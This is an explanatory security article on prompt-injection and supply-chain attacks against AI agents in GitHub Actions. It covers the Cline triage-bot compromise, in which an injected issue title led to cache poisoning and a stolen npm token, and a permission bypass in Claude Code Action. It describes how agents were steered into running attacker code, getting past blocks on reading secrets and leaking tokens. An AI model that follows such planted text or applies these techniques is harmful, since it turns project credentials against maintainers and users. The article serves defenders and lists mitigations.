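# Supply-chain attacks on AI agent toolchains through triage bots and compromised infrastructure

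## How AI agents run inside software projects, and what they trust

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to run commands, edit files or post comments. A growing number of software projects use agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and help with releases. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, collected 13,392 automated processes of this kind from the code-hosting service GitHub.

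These agents work inside the software supply chain, which is everything that goes into a program before it reaches its users: other people's code, the tools that build it, the machines those tools run on and the services that distribute the result. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with one of these, and the damage spreads to everyone downstream who installs a routine update. An agent gives attackers a new place to start. The attack on the coding assistant Cline, for example, began with a bug report and led to an unauthorised release.

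### Where strangers meet a project

A repository holds a project's files and their history. An issue is a post attached to the repository, usually a bug report or a request, and on most public projects anyone with an account can open one. An outsider who wants to change the code makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, edits it, and then opens a pull request, which is a request for the maintainers to merge the edits into the original. Open-source development depends on these contributions, so projects routinely receive text and code from strangers.

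Projects upload finished releases to a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and other people's machines download them from there. Uploading a release requires a publishing token, a credential that lets its holder publish new versions under the project's name. Some packages also contain an install script, a set of commands that runs on the user's machine during installation, before the user starts the program. Someone who steals a publishing token can therefore quickly get code running on many machines.

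### One issue, followed through

When a stranger opens an issue on GitHub, that event can start a workflow, a file of automated steps that the maintainers keep in the repository. GitHub's standard examples of workflows include labelling new issues.

GitHub runs the workflow on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. For each job, it also creates a token, a string that programs use as a password. According to GitHub, this token works only for the workflow's repository and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The workflow may also need other secrets, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that outsiders must not see. Microsoft says a runner may hold secrets such as cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services.

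A triage bot is an automated program that reads new bug reports and labels, answers or routes them. In a project that uses one, one of the remaining workflow steps starts an AI agent, where an older workflow would run a fixed command. Wang and colleagues describe a simplified case adapted from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow builds a prompt from a short instruction to choose labels, the issue's title, its body, and a request for the answer in a fixed format, in that order. A setting lets any GitHub user start the agent.

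The runner sends this prompt to the model, which normally runs on the provider's servers. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The program around the model carries out the call on the runner, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. In the Codex example, a second job then picks the labels out of the answer and uses GitHub's command-line tool to attach them to the issue, where the stranger can see them.

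Many agents get additional tools from MCP servers, programs that connect to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The tool descriptions that each server supplies also go into the prompt.

The stranger's words sat in the prompt beside the maintainers' instructions, and they shaped an answer that later commands took as input. Wang and colleagues call this flaw agentic workflow injection, in which untrusted event text reaches an agent in a workflow and steers the agent or the steps that use its output. The worst outcome is a wrong label if the agent can only suggest labels, but the damage can be much greater if it can run commands and reach a publishing token.

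### What GitHub already holds back

GitHub has dealt with hostile contributors for years, and its protections against their code are fairly well developed. When a pull request from a fork starts an ordinary workflow, the workflow file itself comes from the pull request, so GitHub supplies a read-only token and withholds other secrets. A separate event, pull_request_target, runs the project's own copy of the workflow with secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe as long as nothing from the fork runs. Maintainers break that condition when they download the fork's code and build or test it. Even installing its dependencies can break it, because the contributor controls the files that determine what the installation does.

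In June 2026, GitHub changed the standard step for downloading code so that it refuses the most common unsafe uses of forks. It also scheduled a default block on pull_request_target for 2 December, in public repositories with no policy of their own. But triage bots mostly start from issues and comments. The June change doesn't cover triggers such as comments on issues (GitHub, 2026), and the December block applies only to pull_request_target.

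The cases also involve a second shared resource, the cache, which stores downloaded dependencies and build files so that each new runner doesn't have to fetch them again. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, workflows share caches by branch, regardless of the workflow or job. A labelling workflow can therefore use the same stored files as the workflow that publishes releases. This makes cache poisoning possible, in which an attacker replaces stored build files so that a later, more privileged workflow runs the attacker's code.

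Until June 2026, a workflow started by any event, including a stranger's comment, could write to the cache of a project's default branch. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows outsiders can trigger may still read that cache but can no longer write to it unless a maintainer opts out.

### Why a model cannot keep orders and data apart

Workflows were vulnerable to injection before they used AI agents. In ordinary script injection, a workflow pastes a stranger's text, such as the title of a pull request, directly into a shell script. GitHub's *Script injections* shows how a title with the right punctuation can close the quotation marks around it, so that the shell runs the rest as a command. Branch names and email addresses can be used the same way. The attack works only if the syntax is exactly right, and defenders can prevent it by passing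 the text in a variable that the shell reads as plain text whatever it contains.

Attackers still use the old method. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report that the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments across 61 public repositories, most posted within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Commands in these posts could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code, and Radware found evidence of this in two cases.

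Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. Microsoft found attempts in public repositories hidden in HTML comments, as in the Radware campaign. Browsers don't display these comments, but the comments remain in the raw text a model receives. Prompt injection needs no special punctuation, and the hidden text was ordinary language addressed to the agent. Wang and colleagues describe this as semantic influence over an agent, as opposed to syntactic control over an interpreter.

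In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison has become dangerous because developers who know SQL injection expect a similar cure. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can send a query in a form that guarantees the user's text will never count as a command. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the maintainers' instruction and the stranger's bug report.

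Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking which part of a prompt is data, training models to give their operators' instructions priority, or scanning for known tricks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks one, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Even without a complete fix, models ignore many planted instructions. But the same text may fail on one run and work on the next, and an attacker who can open issues for free can keep trying.

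Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. Willison complains that developers confuse the two and then dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. Prompt injection in a triage bot harms the bot's operator, who may never have seen the injected text.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy" problem. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers gave their compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, permission to write to its home directory so it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file,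 which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy described a compiler that had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it, and no way to keep them apart. Hardy notes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler a new permission. In the same way, a triage bot that reads issues and suggests labels may do no harm for months, until a maintainer gives its workflow a command line or a new secret.

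Hardy proposed fixing the compiler by having users pass it a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not then make the compiler write to it. David C argues that no equivalent exists inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". It is then safest to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has.

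David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who opens an issue cannot read the project's secrets or publish a release, so the agent reading the issue should not be able to either. Taken literally, the rule would even forbid the agent from labelling issues, since strangers usually cannot. In practice, an operator has to decide which small powers the agent can keep because an attacker could do little harm with them.

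### The lethal trifecta

By Willison's quicker test, an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which at the time could read public issues, reach private repositories and open pull requests. An attacker could plant instructions in a public issue that made the agent copy private material into a public pull request. Even loading an image from a web address is enough to send data out, because the address can contain the stolen data.

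The trifecta tests for data theft, but supply-chain attackers often want to change something. An agent that can alter a project's code can harm the project's users without sending any secrets out. The Agents Rule of Two, the version that Microsoft recommends, therefore suits software projects better. It keeps the first two conditions and widens the third to include changing state as well as communicating externally. Under the rule, no workflow should meet all three conditions at once. A triage bot with a publishing token and access to a command line fails both tests.

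### Two routes to an agent

Attackers reach agents in software projects by two routes. One is the text an agent reads: issues, pull requests, comments, web pages and files in the repository. Wang and colleagues assume an outside attacker who has no control over the workflow files, settings or secrets. They also assume that GitHub, the runner, the model provider and the maintainers' accounts are uncompromised. The operator in effect trusts everyone who can post text where the agent will read it, often including anonymous bug reporters whom few operators would say they trust. The operator also trusts the model to treat that text as data, and relies on whoever wrote the workflow to have limited who can start the agent and what it can do.

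The second attack route is through the components and services the agent depends on, and it breaks the assumption that this infrastructure is sound. The operator trusts the company that makes the agent, the developers who wrote its plugins and every package it installs, the registries that deliver them, the people who run its MCP servers, and the model provider. Some operators add an API router, a service that forwards requests between an agent and model providers and can read and change them. The operator never picked many of these parties, because packages bring in other packages.

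An attacker on this route may not need to manipulate the model, since a tampered package can run its own code. In August 2026 Willison agreed with a reader that one attack on a Claude agent was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website involved. Willison called it a "confused environment" attack, and better resistance to planted instructions would not have helped against it.

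Attackers can combine malicious components with planted text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that an agent cannot tell from legitimate ones and that hide instructions in their tool descriptions. Text planted in an issue can also get an attacker the token needed to publish a malicious component.

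## The Cline triage bot, 2025–2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers run as an extension in an editor such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code), or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI, installed from npm. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a triage bot to its GitHub repository. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the CLI that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

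The security researcher Adnan Khan had found a way to reach that token through the bot weeks earlier. Khan (2026) explained in *Clinejection* that an attacker needed only a GitHub account and a suitably worded issue title. The title could get the attacker's code onto one temporary runner, and weaknesses elsewhere in Cline's release process made it possible to reach the token from there.

### The bot's powers

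The workflow used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running its coding agent on GitHub. The maintainers had configured it to run whenever any GitHub user opened an issue. The prompt described Claude as a first responder for Cline's issues and included the issue's number, author and title, with the title copied exactly as the user had typed it.

Claude could read and search files, which a triage bot plausibly needs, but it could also write files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. The maintainers had been more careful with the workflow's GitHub permissions. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Khan adds that the only secret directly exposed was the key for Anthropic's API, which runs the model. A reviewer who read only the workflow file might reasonably have concluded that an attacker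 could do little except run up Cline's API bill.

### From a title to running code

Khan worded the example title as an error message, with an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before continuing the triage. The package's address appeared to lead to Cline's own repository. This works because GitHub makes a commit (a saved set of changes) pushed to a fork reachable through the original repository's address as well. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the commit stays reachable even after the owner deletes the fork.

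The package's install script ran as soon as Claude started the installation, before Claude could inspect it. To stop the attack at this point, Claude would have had to refuse a routine-looking request to install something from the project it was working for.

Khan tested this on a separate copy of Cline's repository, using a personal API key and a small change to the workflow that turned on detailed logging. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, "happily executed" the payload in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many attempts there were. The test covered only this first step. Khan worked out the rest of the route from Cline's public workflow files and earlier research on GitHub's cache.

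### How the cache led to the release workflow

A cache entry is a compressed archive that GitHub stores under a key and a version. A workflow usually computes the key from a file that lists the project's exact dependencies, so the key changes when the dependencies do. The version is a hash computed mainly from the paths of the stored files. When a later workflow requests the same key and version, it downloads the archive and unpacks it.

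In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) found that the machine saving an entry chooses both labels and that GitHub's server doesn't check them against the contents. An attacker can therefore store anything under the labels that another workflow will request. The program that unpacked the archive didn't check which files it contained, so an entry meant to contain only dependencies could overwrite other files, including ones the workflow was about to run. Every job also received a credential for the cache, even if its workflow didn't use caching.

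Khan used the technique in 2024 to show that an attacker could reach the deployment secrets for the websites of Angular, Google's web framework. GitHub's security staff confirmed the behaviour Khan reported but judged that it posed no significant risk.

Cline's triage bot ran on the repository's default branch, so it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC. That workflow restored its dependencies from the cache before publishing. The cache keys came from public files, so anyone could compute them. The workflow for production releases, which most users install, did not use the cache.

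Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage bot did not have permission to delete one. But GitHub gives each repository 10 GB of free cache space and, when a project exceeds its limit, evicts the least recently used entries. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub evicts the legitimate entries, then store poisoned ones under the same labels.

### A faster eviction schedule

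In 2024, Khan observed that GitHub evicted old cache entries about once a day, and sometimes took two days, so an attacker had to wait. The cache credential worked for six hours, even after the job that received it had ended, which covered part of the wait. By January 2025, GitHub had stopped the credential from working after the job ended, so an attacker had to do everything while the job was still running. A job on GitHub's own machines can last at most six hours, so a daily eviction would usually come too late.

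GitHub then shortened the wait for eviction. Its *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced that from November it would check cache sizes every hour instead of every 24 hours. On 20 November, GitHub began selling extra cache space and confirmed that it would automatically evict the least recently used entries of any project over its limit (GitHub, 2025). Khan and Cline both describe eviction after this change as immediate, whereas GitHub's notice specifies hourly checks. Even hourly checks are fast enough for the attack, because they fall well within one six-hour job. An attacker could now flood the cache, wait for the eviction and plant the replacements in a single run of the triage bot, a process that Khan estimates takes minutes.

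GitHub was managing storage, and although the old daily schedule had never been a security measure, it had slowed attackers down. From December 2025, the month Cline introduced its bot, Khan's open-source demonstration tool Cacheract could perform the whole sequence in a single run.

### Test credentials that could publish the real product

The nightly workflow held three publishing tokens, one for npm and one for each of the two stores that carry Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. Even if these tokens were separate from Cline's production credentials, anyone who stole them could publish to all of Cline's users. Both extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same identity. On npm a token can be limited to one package, but the nightly and production versions of the CLI were releases of the same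 package.

Cline later told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced its exposure. But the approval protected only the release workflow, so someone with a valid token could bypass it by uploading directly to the registry.

The extension was the more valuable target. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and many code editors update extensions automatically. An extension also runs with its user's full permissions, often on a machine that holds source code and passwords for other systems.

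### Disclosure, and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. Another researcher tried to reach the team on Discord, and Khan sent a second email on 8 January. A direct message to Cline's chief executive followed on 18 January. A last email on 7 February received what appeared to be an automatic reply with a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report.

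Cline acted within 30 minutes. It removed the AI workflows, stopped using the cache in workflows that handled publishing credentials, and began replacing those credentials and revoking the old ones. The next day an anonymous correspondent wrote to Khan claiming to hold working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. Cline also said it had checked the releases published since 21 December, including 41 on npm, and found none that were unauthorised.

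Cline was right about the releases but wrong about the tokens. Its staff had correctly replaced the credentials for the two extension stores. On npm, however, they had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They had tried to verify the work using npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself after a rotation. It also admitted to Khan that its response to the January report had been unacceptable.

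### What version 2.3.0 did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the CLI. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) compared it with the legitimate version 2.2.3 and found that only one file had changed. The attacker had raised the version number and added an install script that downloaded the latest OpenClaw and made it available across the user's machine. The Cline program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release.

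The security company StepSecurity noticed the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Its report, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), lists two warning signs besides the new script: a user account had published the version by hand, and the version lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases carried. Those releases had used trusted publishing, which replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials tied to a verified workflow. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) notes that Cline had apparently enabled trusted publishing without disabling the older method, so a stored token still worked. Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing.

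Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later it deprecated the unauthorised version, 2.3.0, and then revoked the correct token. Version 2.3.0 had been the current release for about eight hours.

### Downloads and compromised machines

StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Other writers soon reported this as the number of victims, as in the headline of a blog post that LWN shared in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

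A download is one transfer of a package from the registry, so the download count can overstate how many machines received OpenClaw. A build server may fetch the same package many times a day, and security companies download new releases to scan them without installing them. Some users also block install scripts, which would have prevented OpenClaw from being installed. The count can also be too low, because a company that keeps its own copy of npm packages can supply many machines from one download.

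Plate reports that npm recorded 418,545 downloads of Cline in the 30 days to 17 February, which averages about 4,650 every eight hours. The 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version therefore seem to be no more than the package's normal traffic, an unknown share of which is automated. Some of the scripts did run, and Microsoft's threat intelligence team observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). No public source gives a count of affected machines.

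Security researchers also disagreed about the risk posed by an installed copy of OpenClaw. Likhith called it a persistent foothold, because OpenClaw can run commands, read files and keep a background service running after a restart. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, replied that the script neither installed nor started that service. Readers at LWN added that OpenClaw does nothing useful until someone connects it to a model, which the release did not do. Plate's account fits the contents of the package better. Every machine that ran the script executed a command that an intruder had chosen, but there is no evidence that the intruder could control those machines afterwards.

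### How the attacker got in

Cline had removed the triage bot before the attack of 17 February, so the release depended on a token stolen earlier. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that Khan's post of 9 February led to the attack, although Snyk describes an unknown actor exploiting the same flaw eight days after that disclosure.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence of when and how the bot was attacked. Bargury, a security researcher, investigated with Raptor, a tool built on Anthropic's coding agent, and searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. He recovered a deleted issue, number 8904, from Cline's real repository. An account called glthub-actions, whose name imitates GitHub's automation with a lowercase L in place of an i, had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January with a prompt injection in the title. About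 five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

The title directed Claude to a commit in the account's own fork, where an install script would fetch and run another program. Bargury could not recover that program, so what it did on Cline's runner has to be inferred from later events.

Khan reports that several of Cline's nightly release runs failed between 31 January and 3 February. In these runs, the clean-up phase of the standard step that downloads a project's code failed and printed nothing, which almost never happens in legitimate runs. A faulty Cacheract installation would cause this, because Cacheract hides by altering that step so that its clean-up phase runs the attacker's program. The anonymous email about working credentials came a week later, and someone used one of those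 credentials a week after that.

SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of the theft. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the bot and the cache, but it does not include logs showing the token leaving a runner. Still, the order of events fits Khan's route at each stage, and no source offers another explanation. Bargury's report dates the theft of the credentials to the minute issue 8904 appeared, which is less convincing. The triage bot had no publishing tokens, and that night's scheduled release should already have started, so an attacker using Khan's route would have had to wait for a later nightly run.

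### How the attacker learned of the flaw

On 2 January, the day after the private report to Cline, Khan's test issues were publicly visible on Khan's mirror. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the mirror had stayed public until recently. In a statement quoted in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan denied testing openly on Cline's own repository and said that someone else had found the proof of concept and used it against Cline.

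The attacker probably copied Khan's tests, although the weakness could have been found independently, since the security company Aikido had already described this kind of misconfiguration under the name PromptPwnd. The title of issue 8904 closely followed the tests and told Claude to install a helper package with the same invented name, which two people are unlikely to have chosen by chance. Khan had protected Cline's systems by testing on a mirror, but the mirror was public and probably revealed the method to the attacker, whereas a private one would have protected the systems equally well.

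Bargury is confident that glthub-actions belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards. On 26 and 27 January the account had tried to inject commands through branch names in a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless payload in version 2.3.0 also suggests a bug hunter, and Plate thought the release seemed more like a prank than a serious attack. But the account had a deceptive name, and whoever made the release put software on strangers' machines without their consent, which no ordinary reward programme would permit.

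It is also uncertain who published version 2.3.0. The draft report in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log of the investigation, leaves open whether it was glthub-actions or a third party who had obtained the stolen tokens.

### The "low severity" rating

Cline's advisory on the release, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), lists the severity as "low". Bargury objected that the breach was "as high as it gets" and wrote in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* that the rating was one reason to start investigating.

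Cline bases its case on what happened to users. The payload was harmless, and the release was available for eight hours and affected only the CLI. Cline's audit of the extension stores matched every version to an authorised build. Plate also judged the overall impact low and told users that they did not need to replace their passwords and keys. Snyk was more cautious and advised users to replace any credentials an affected machine could reach.

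Public databases of malicious software treated the release more severely. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists version 2.3.0 as malicious code, based on reports from Amazon, Google and GitHub, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) rates it critical. Both entries acknowledge that OpenClaw is not malicious, but the release was listed because an intruder had added an install script.

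Much of the disagreement comes from people rating different things. "Low" fairly describes the harm that version 2.3.0 is known to have done, but not the breach itself, in which an outsider gained the power to run any code on the machines of everyone who updated Cline. For some days before 9 February, that power probably extended to the editor extension and its millions of users. The damage stayed small because of the attacker's restraint, which Cline could not control. The rating matters because many companies use severity to decide which advisories to read first. Bargury's draft report gave separate ratings, high for the vulnerability and low for its actual impact.

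### Where one change would have been enough

The attack needed every link to hold. The table gives one change for each that would have stopped it there.

| Link in the attack | Why it worked | A change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger starts the bot | The workflow accepted issues from any GitHub user | Run the bot only after a maintainer approves the issue |
| The stranger's words reach the model | The prompt included the title | Keep all outsiders' text away from the agent, which would end its use for triage |
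| The model runs the attacker's code | Claude could use a shell | Remove the shell and limit the agent to reading files and a few fixed actions on issues |
| The bot's job poisons the cache | Any job on the default branch could write to the shared cache | Give jobs that outsiders can start read-only access to the cache |
| The nightly release loads the poisoned files | It restored dependencies from the cache | Download dependencies afresh for every release |
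| Nightly tokens publish production versions | Both used the same publisher and the same npm package | Publish nightly versions under a separate identity and package name |
| The stolen npm token works after the fix | Staff deleted a different token | Try the old token after revoking it |

Some of these changes have much larger drawbacks than others. Requiring approval for each issue eliminates most of the time savings the bot was meant to provide. Snyk recommends that developers never paste titles directly into prompts, but a model that fetches the title another way can still follow instructions in it. Removing the shell would have sacrificed little, since the bot didn't need one to choose labels and write replies. Cline has said that any future bot will have read-only access and no shell.

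Downloading dependencies afresh would have added a few minutes to each nightly release, a delay Khan considers worthwhile in any workflow that holds publishing tokens. Fresh downloads would have protected Cline even if an attacker had fully controlled the bot.

In June 2026, four months after the attack, GitHub restricted which workflows can write to the cache. This would have stopped a bot like Cline's from planting the poisoned entries. But the restriction depends on the event that starts the workflow, and scheduled workflows can still write. A triage bot that runs every hour and reads the latest issues is exposed to the same text from strangers and can still poison the cache.

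## The permission flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action

Cline's maintainers chose to let any GitHub user start their triage bot. Anthropic designed Claude Code Action, the component they used, to take instructions by default only from people who can already change a project's code. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that a stranger could bypass that default and gain write access to the repository. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026 and published it on 1 June. Anthropic ran the action on the action's own source repository, so the flaw also threatened projects that had configured everything correctly.

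### How the action decided whom to obey

The action has two modes. In tag mode, Claude starts when someone mentions it in an issue, a comment or a review. In agent mode, the workflow supplies a prompt and Claude starts as soon as the triggering event occurs, which suits triage bots.

By default, Claude works through the Claude GitHub App. A GitHub App is a software account that its owner registers with GitHub and that administrators install on chosen repositories, granting it permissions. Claude's app can read and change a project's code and workflow files, as well as its issues, discussions and pull requests. To keep strangers from using that much power, the action checks whether the account that triggered the event has write access, and stops if it doesn't.

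The check let through any account whose name ended in the suffix GitHub gives to apps, without looking up its permissions. This was unsafe because anyone can register an app, and GitHub lets an app open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An attacker could register an app, install it on their own repository and use its credentials to open an issue on the target, which the action would accept as if it came from a trusted account. RyotaK grants that the exception seems reasonable at first glance, since administrators normally decide which apps to install.

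Tag mode blocked this trick by also checking that the account belonged to a human, but agent mode lacked that check. *Security*, Anthropic's security document for the action, has said since at least November 2025 that apps and bots could not trigger the action by default. A maintainer who had read the documentation carefully would have had no reason to suspect that they could.

### From a hijacked run to write access

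RyotaK's worked example is the triage workflow from the repository of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its maintainers had given Claude far less access than Cline's maintainers had. Claude could list labels with one fixed command and read, search and update issues through an MCP server, but the workflow did not give it a general shell.

However, Claude Code allows some simple commands, such as those that display a file, without approval. Claude could therefore do more than the workflow file listed. RyotaK planted instructions disguised as an error message in an issue, and refined the wording until Claude consistently ran the commands they contained.

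Those commands read the environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Workflows commonly pass secrets this way. Claude Code blocked the obvious methods of reading these variables, but RyotaK found others. He describes such blocks as "defense-in-depth, not a security boundary". Claude, which had permission to update issues, then wrote the values into the attacker's issue, where anyone could read them.

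The most valuable data were a web address and a password that together let a workflow prove its identity. Using the OpenID Connect standard, GitHub issues a signed statement that a particular workflow is running in a particular repository. Claude Code Action requests this statement and sends it to Anthropic's server, which verifies the signature and returns a token for the Claude GitHub App on that repository. An attacker who has the address and password can make the same two requests and get the same token, which gives write access to the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflows.

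Trusted publishing, which Cline now uses for npm, relies on the same kind of signed statement. The signature only identifies the workflow that made the request, so a hijacked workflow can still make a valid request.

The app's broad permissions made the stolen token more dangerous than necessary. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Security* still listed write access to workflows among the permissions for future features, which the action did not yet use. Anthropic explains that one app serves several Claude products and that GitHub doesn't let administrators accept only some of an app's permissions. An organisation can instead register its own app with only the three permissions the action needs, for code, issues and pull requests.

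### Why Anthropic's own repository mattered most

The action's own repository ran a similar workflow in agent mode. A stranger could have opened an issue there, obtained the app's token and pushed malicious code into the action itself.

Each time a project's workflow uses the action, the runner downloads it from Anthropic's repository. Anthropic's examples refer to the action by a moving label, v1, that follows the newest release. When another flaw in the action was fixed, users of v1 and similar labels received the fix automatically (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026). Malicious code would have reached them the same way and run in workflows that hold an Anthropic key and often a token that can change the project's code. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* puts the number of downstream projects in the thousands.

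RyotaK writes that every repository using the action would have been compromised. That is a little too strong, because some projects use pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or content hash so that it cannot change unnoticed. A project that had pinned the action to a commit hash would have kept running the old code. (It would also have kept the permission flaw until someone updated the hash.)

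RyotaK ran all his tests in his own repositories, not Anthropic's. They show that the method worked, but not whether another safeguard on Anthropic's repository would have slowed an attacker. The Hacker News (2026) reported no public sign that anyone had used the method against a live target.

Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10, or high severity, on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It paid RyotaK $3,800, plus $1,000 for additional bypasses. RyotaK called Anthropic very responsive but argued that researchers have too little incentive to study supply chains, given the possible damage. The payments do look small for a route into thousands of repositories.

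### A risky setting in the official example

While studying the bypass, RyotaK noticed that attackers did not need it for many projects. The action's `allowed_non_write_users` setting lets either named users or everyone start Claude without write access. Anthropic's example triage workflow and the triage workflow in the Claude Code repository both allowed everyone. Without a setting like this, a bot that sorts bug reports from the public would ignore most of them.

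In its documentation, Anthropic called the setting risky and advised using it only in workflows with very limited permissions, such as one that can only write to issues. RyotaK argued that even the recommended use was unsafe. Permission to write to issues also lets an attacker edit or delete other people's issues. The workflow must hold an Anthropic API key, which is valuable to an attacker. The action also posted a summary of Claude's work on the workflow's public results page by default, so a hijacked agent could leak a secret there even if it had no tool for sending data outside.

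Many projects copied the example, including its weakness. Attackers exploited variants of this misconfiguration before June, including Cline's, according to RyotaK's timeline. RyotaK had reported the problem to Anthropic on 17 January, eleven days before the malicious issue appeared on Cline's repository. A quick correction to the example probably would not have protected Cline, whose workflow was already running and gave Claude a full shell.

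### Chaining a weak workflow to a strong one

RyotaK showed that an attacker could use even a triage workflow that can only write to issues to reach a more powerful workflow in the same repository.

The attacker first opens an issue on a project whose triage bot accepts issues from anyone. The issue tricks Claude into including the job's GitHub token in the public summary. The attacker can then use the token to edit any issue in the project, including those maintainers wrote.

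Many projects with a triage bot also run the standard workflow that Anthropic's installer creates. This workflow runs in tag mode, responding when someone with write access mentions Claude. The attacker waits for a maintainer to do this in an issue. After the workflow starts but before Claude fetches the issue, the attacker uses the stolen token to insert instructions into the maintainer's text. The action has already checked the maintainer's permissions, so Claude receives the altered text as a request from a trusted person. The workflow can request a signed identity statement, which the attacker can use to get the app's token and, with it, write access to the code.

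Each workflow looks defensible on its own, because the triage bot has few permissions even though it accepts strangers, and the standard workflow limits its broader permissions to trusted users. The chain works because both workflows read the same issues, and anyone who can edit an issue can change what its author appears to have written.

The chain is harder to exploit than the app bypass because a maintainer would have to call Claude before the triage job ended and the stolen token expired, a limit that RyotaK doesn't discuss. This might happen often on a busy project, but on a quiet one the attacker could keep opening issues and never get the chance.

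### Anthropic's repairs from January to April

Anthropic closed the app bypass within four days of the report. Its *fix* (2026), merged on 15 January and released in version 1.0.30, added tag mode's human check to agent mode. Anthropic publicly described the change as a way to keep bots from triggering Claude in a loop, a problem users had complained about, and didn't mention strangers' apps. Companies often keep quiet about a security fix until most users have it, but maintainers who had pinned an older version could not have known from this description that they needed to update quickly.

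Some maintainers noticed the change because it broke their workflows. On 19 January a developer who maintains automated reviews of Linux kernel patches wrote that the project had "unknowingly relied on the bug", because a bot started its reviews. The developer fixed the workflow by naming the bots it should accept. Anthropic's setting for this also takes a wildcard that accepts every bot, which brings back much of the original flaw. As Anthropic now warns, the action doesn't check the permissions of bots on the list, so on a public repository the wildcard may accept an app created by anyone.

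The problems with the example workflow took longer to fix. RyotaK's timeline records several rounds of repairs and new bypasses between February and April. Anthropic first turned off the public summary by default, which removed the easiest way to get a secret out.

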